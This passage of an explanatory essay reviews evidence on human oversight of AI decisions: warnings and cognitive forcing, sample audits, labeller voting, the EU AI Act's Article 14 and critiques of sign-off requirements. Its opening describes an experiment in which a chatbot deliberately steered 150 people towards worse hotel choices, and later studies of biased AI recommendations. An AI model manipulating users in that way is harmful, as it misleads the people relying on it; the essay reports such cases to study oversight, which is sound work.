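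Later experiments have often found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that pushed them towards poor choices, such as a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. People followed the chatbot 71.7% of the time with no protection and 53.7% of the time with a well-timed warning. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed it 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its results don't suggest that the extra work helped. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. Answering first also did not help in the heart-sound trial or in Everett and colleagues' trial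 of diagnosis.

The AI's wording may matter more in such emergencies. In experiments published in 2022 as *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The researchers varied the caller's race and religion at random. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When the same AI flagged a risk of violence without recommending anything, its bias did not carry over to people's decisions.

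Other designs leave more of the reasoning to people. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people write out their reasons for changing an investment portfolio, and an AI then added comments. Their portfolios were slightly better than when an AI just recommended funds, but the writing took more effort and the comments gave them fewer new ideas. Participants split evenly over which approach they preferred.

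In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), one group saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to complete the reasoning themselves. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw no explanation, but more often than people who saw the full explanation.

One small study did favour using the AI as a check afterwards. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested eight sleep specialists who marked brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. Their counts were more accurate when they marked a recording first and then reviewed it with the AI than when they had the AI's help from the start. Reviewing afterwards also took longer, and most of the specialists preferred having help from the start. The researchers judged accuracy against the same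 clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI.

None of this shows whether the effects last. A person who has to justify every decision may write careful reasons on the first day and paste in a stock phrase by the hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 publications on randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They split the total effect at any point into two parts:

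total effect = effect on a first-time user + effect of habituation

If a warning screen raises a new user's accuracy by six points, but the user loses four of those points after getting used to it, a one-day experiment would show a six-point gain even though the lasting gain is two.

### Reviewing a sample

An organisation could also ask people to review fewer cases more carefully. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the kinds of answer the AI marked badly or concentrated on borderline cases. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught.

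Sending people only the AI's low-confidence cases saves the most time, but it misses high-confidence errors. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs would have had few cases flagged this way, because it predicted costs well. A random sample also includes high-confidence answers.

An audit of a sample can also reveal a bias that nobody could see in a single file. Suppose a biased label lowers restaurant owners' scores by 5 points, and a careful assessor's score for any one applicant typically differs from the model's by 10 points anyway. A reviewer who finds a 5-point difference in one file has no reason to suspect a bias. But if auditors re-score 100 restaurant owners and 100 other applicants, most of the random differences cancel out. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is then

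√(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ 1.4 points

so a 5-point bias stands out clearly.

Auditing a random sample also gives an estimate of the error rate. If auditors carefully examine 300 random decisions and find no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Approval records can't provide this estimate, because reviewers may approve decisions without examining them.

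Audits work only if the auditors have a sound standard to judge by. If they distrust restaurants themselves, they will not notice a model's bias against them. They should also score each file before seeing the model's score. To learn whether applicants the model refuses would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to a random few of them and accept some defaults.

An audit also comes too late to help the people whose cases are sampled, and it can easily miss rare disasters. If two payments in 10,000 would ruin the company, a random sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Large payments therefore still need a check before they go out.

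No trial seems to directly compare sample audits with case-by-case approval. The closest evidence is Obermeyer and colleagues' study, an audit that compared thousands of patients and exposed a bias that doctors had barely corrected when they considered patients one at a time.

### Safeguards at the input

The largest measured improvement at the input came from correcting the hospital algorithm's label, which changed from cost alone to a mix of cost and health. To find a bad label, an organisation has to measure its real goal and compare the label with that measure separately for each group. There is no good evidence on how often routine checks would catch a bad label before a system goes into use.

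Using several labellers for each example reduces random errors. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues found that, on one task of rating the emotions in news headlines, it took an average of four online workers' labels to match the quality of an expert's. If three labellers are each right with probability p and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting helps less in practice than in theory, because people find the same cases difficult. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found that people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting would have raised that to 75.6% if their mistakes had been unrelated, but raised it only to 70.5%, about a third of the possible gain.

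People who had an AI's help during the task made more varied mistakes, so they gained more from voting. This is a little surprising, since people who rely on the same machine might make the same mistakes, as the annotators in Fort and Sagot's study did when correcting machine suggestions. A company that lets its labellers use AI should therefore test whether their errors have become more alike.

Asking users structured questions is the obvious safeguard when they consult a chatbot, but the evidence is limited to results such as the 11-point gain for users of the symptom app Ada. Ada differs from a chatbot in many ways, so the questions may not account for the whole gain.

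### Laws that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces from street cameras, two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

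The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 allows most of the arrangements above because it requires oversight to suit the risk and the context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, or explicitly require evidence that the overseers improve decisions. Awareness of bias may not achieve much. When European Commission researchers warned professionals that relying on an AI could lead them to discriminate, the professionals still followed the AI.

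In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of these algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. That official may also take the blame for an error she misses, instead of the people who bought or built the system.

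Under Green's proposal, before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency went ahead. His argument concerns governments, but a bank could also use a loan officer's signature to defend a bad model.

People often reply that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Faas and colleagues list accountability and the place of human judgment in decisions about people's lives among the ethical reasons for it. An applicant whose bank never reported her credit limit needs someone who can listen to her, correct the record and change the decision. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision in many cases where a machine alone has made an important decision about them. A study that only counts correct decisions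 would not measure these benefits.

These purposes may require a different person from the one who approves files all day. According to Sarah Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An official who has 15 seconds for each file lacks the necessary knowledge, and holding her responsible for the outcome would be unfair. A smaller number of officials hearing appeals, with the time and authority to reopen cases, could do more for accountability and for applicants' ability to challenge decisions.

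The argument from dignity is harder to satisfy this way. Some people believe that a machine should never decide certain matters, such as whether someone goes to prison, even if it would decide them more accurately. On that view, a right of appeal is not enough, because a person should make the original decision. Having a judge sign whatever the machine recommends is not enough either, because the judge hasn't really made the decision.
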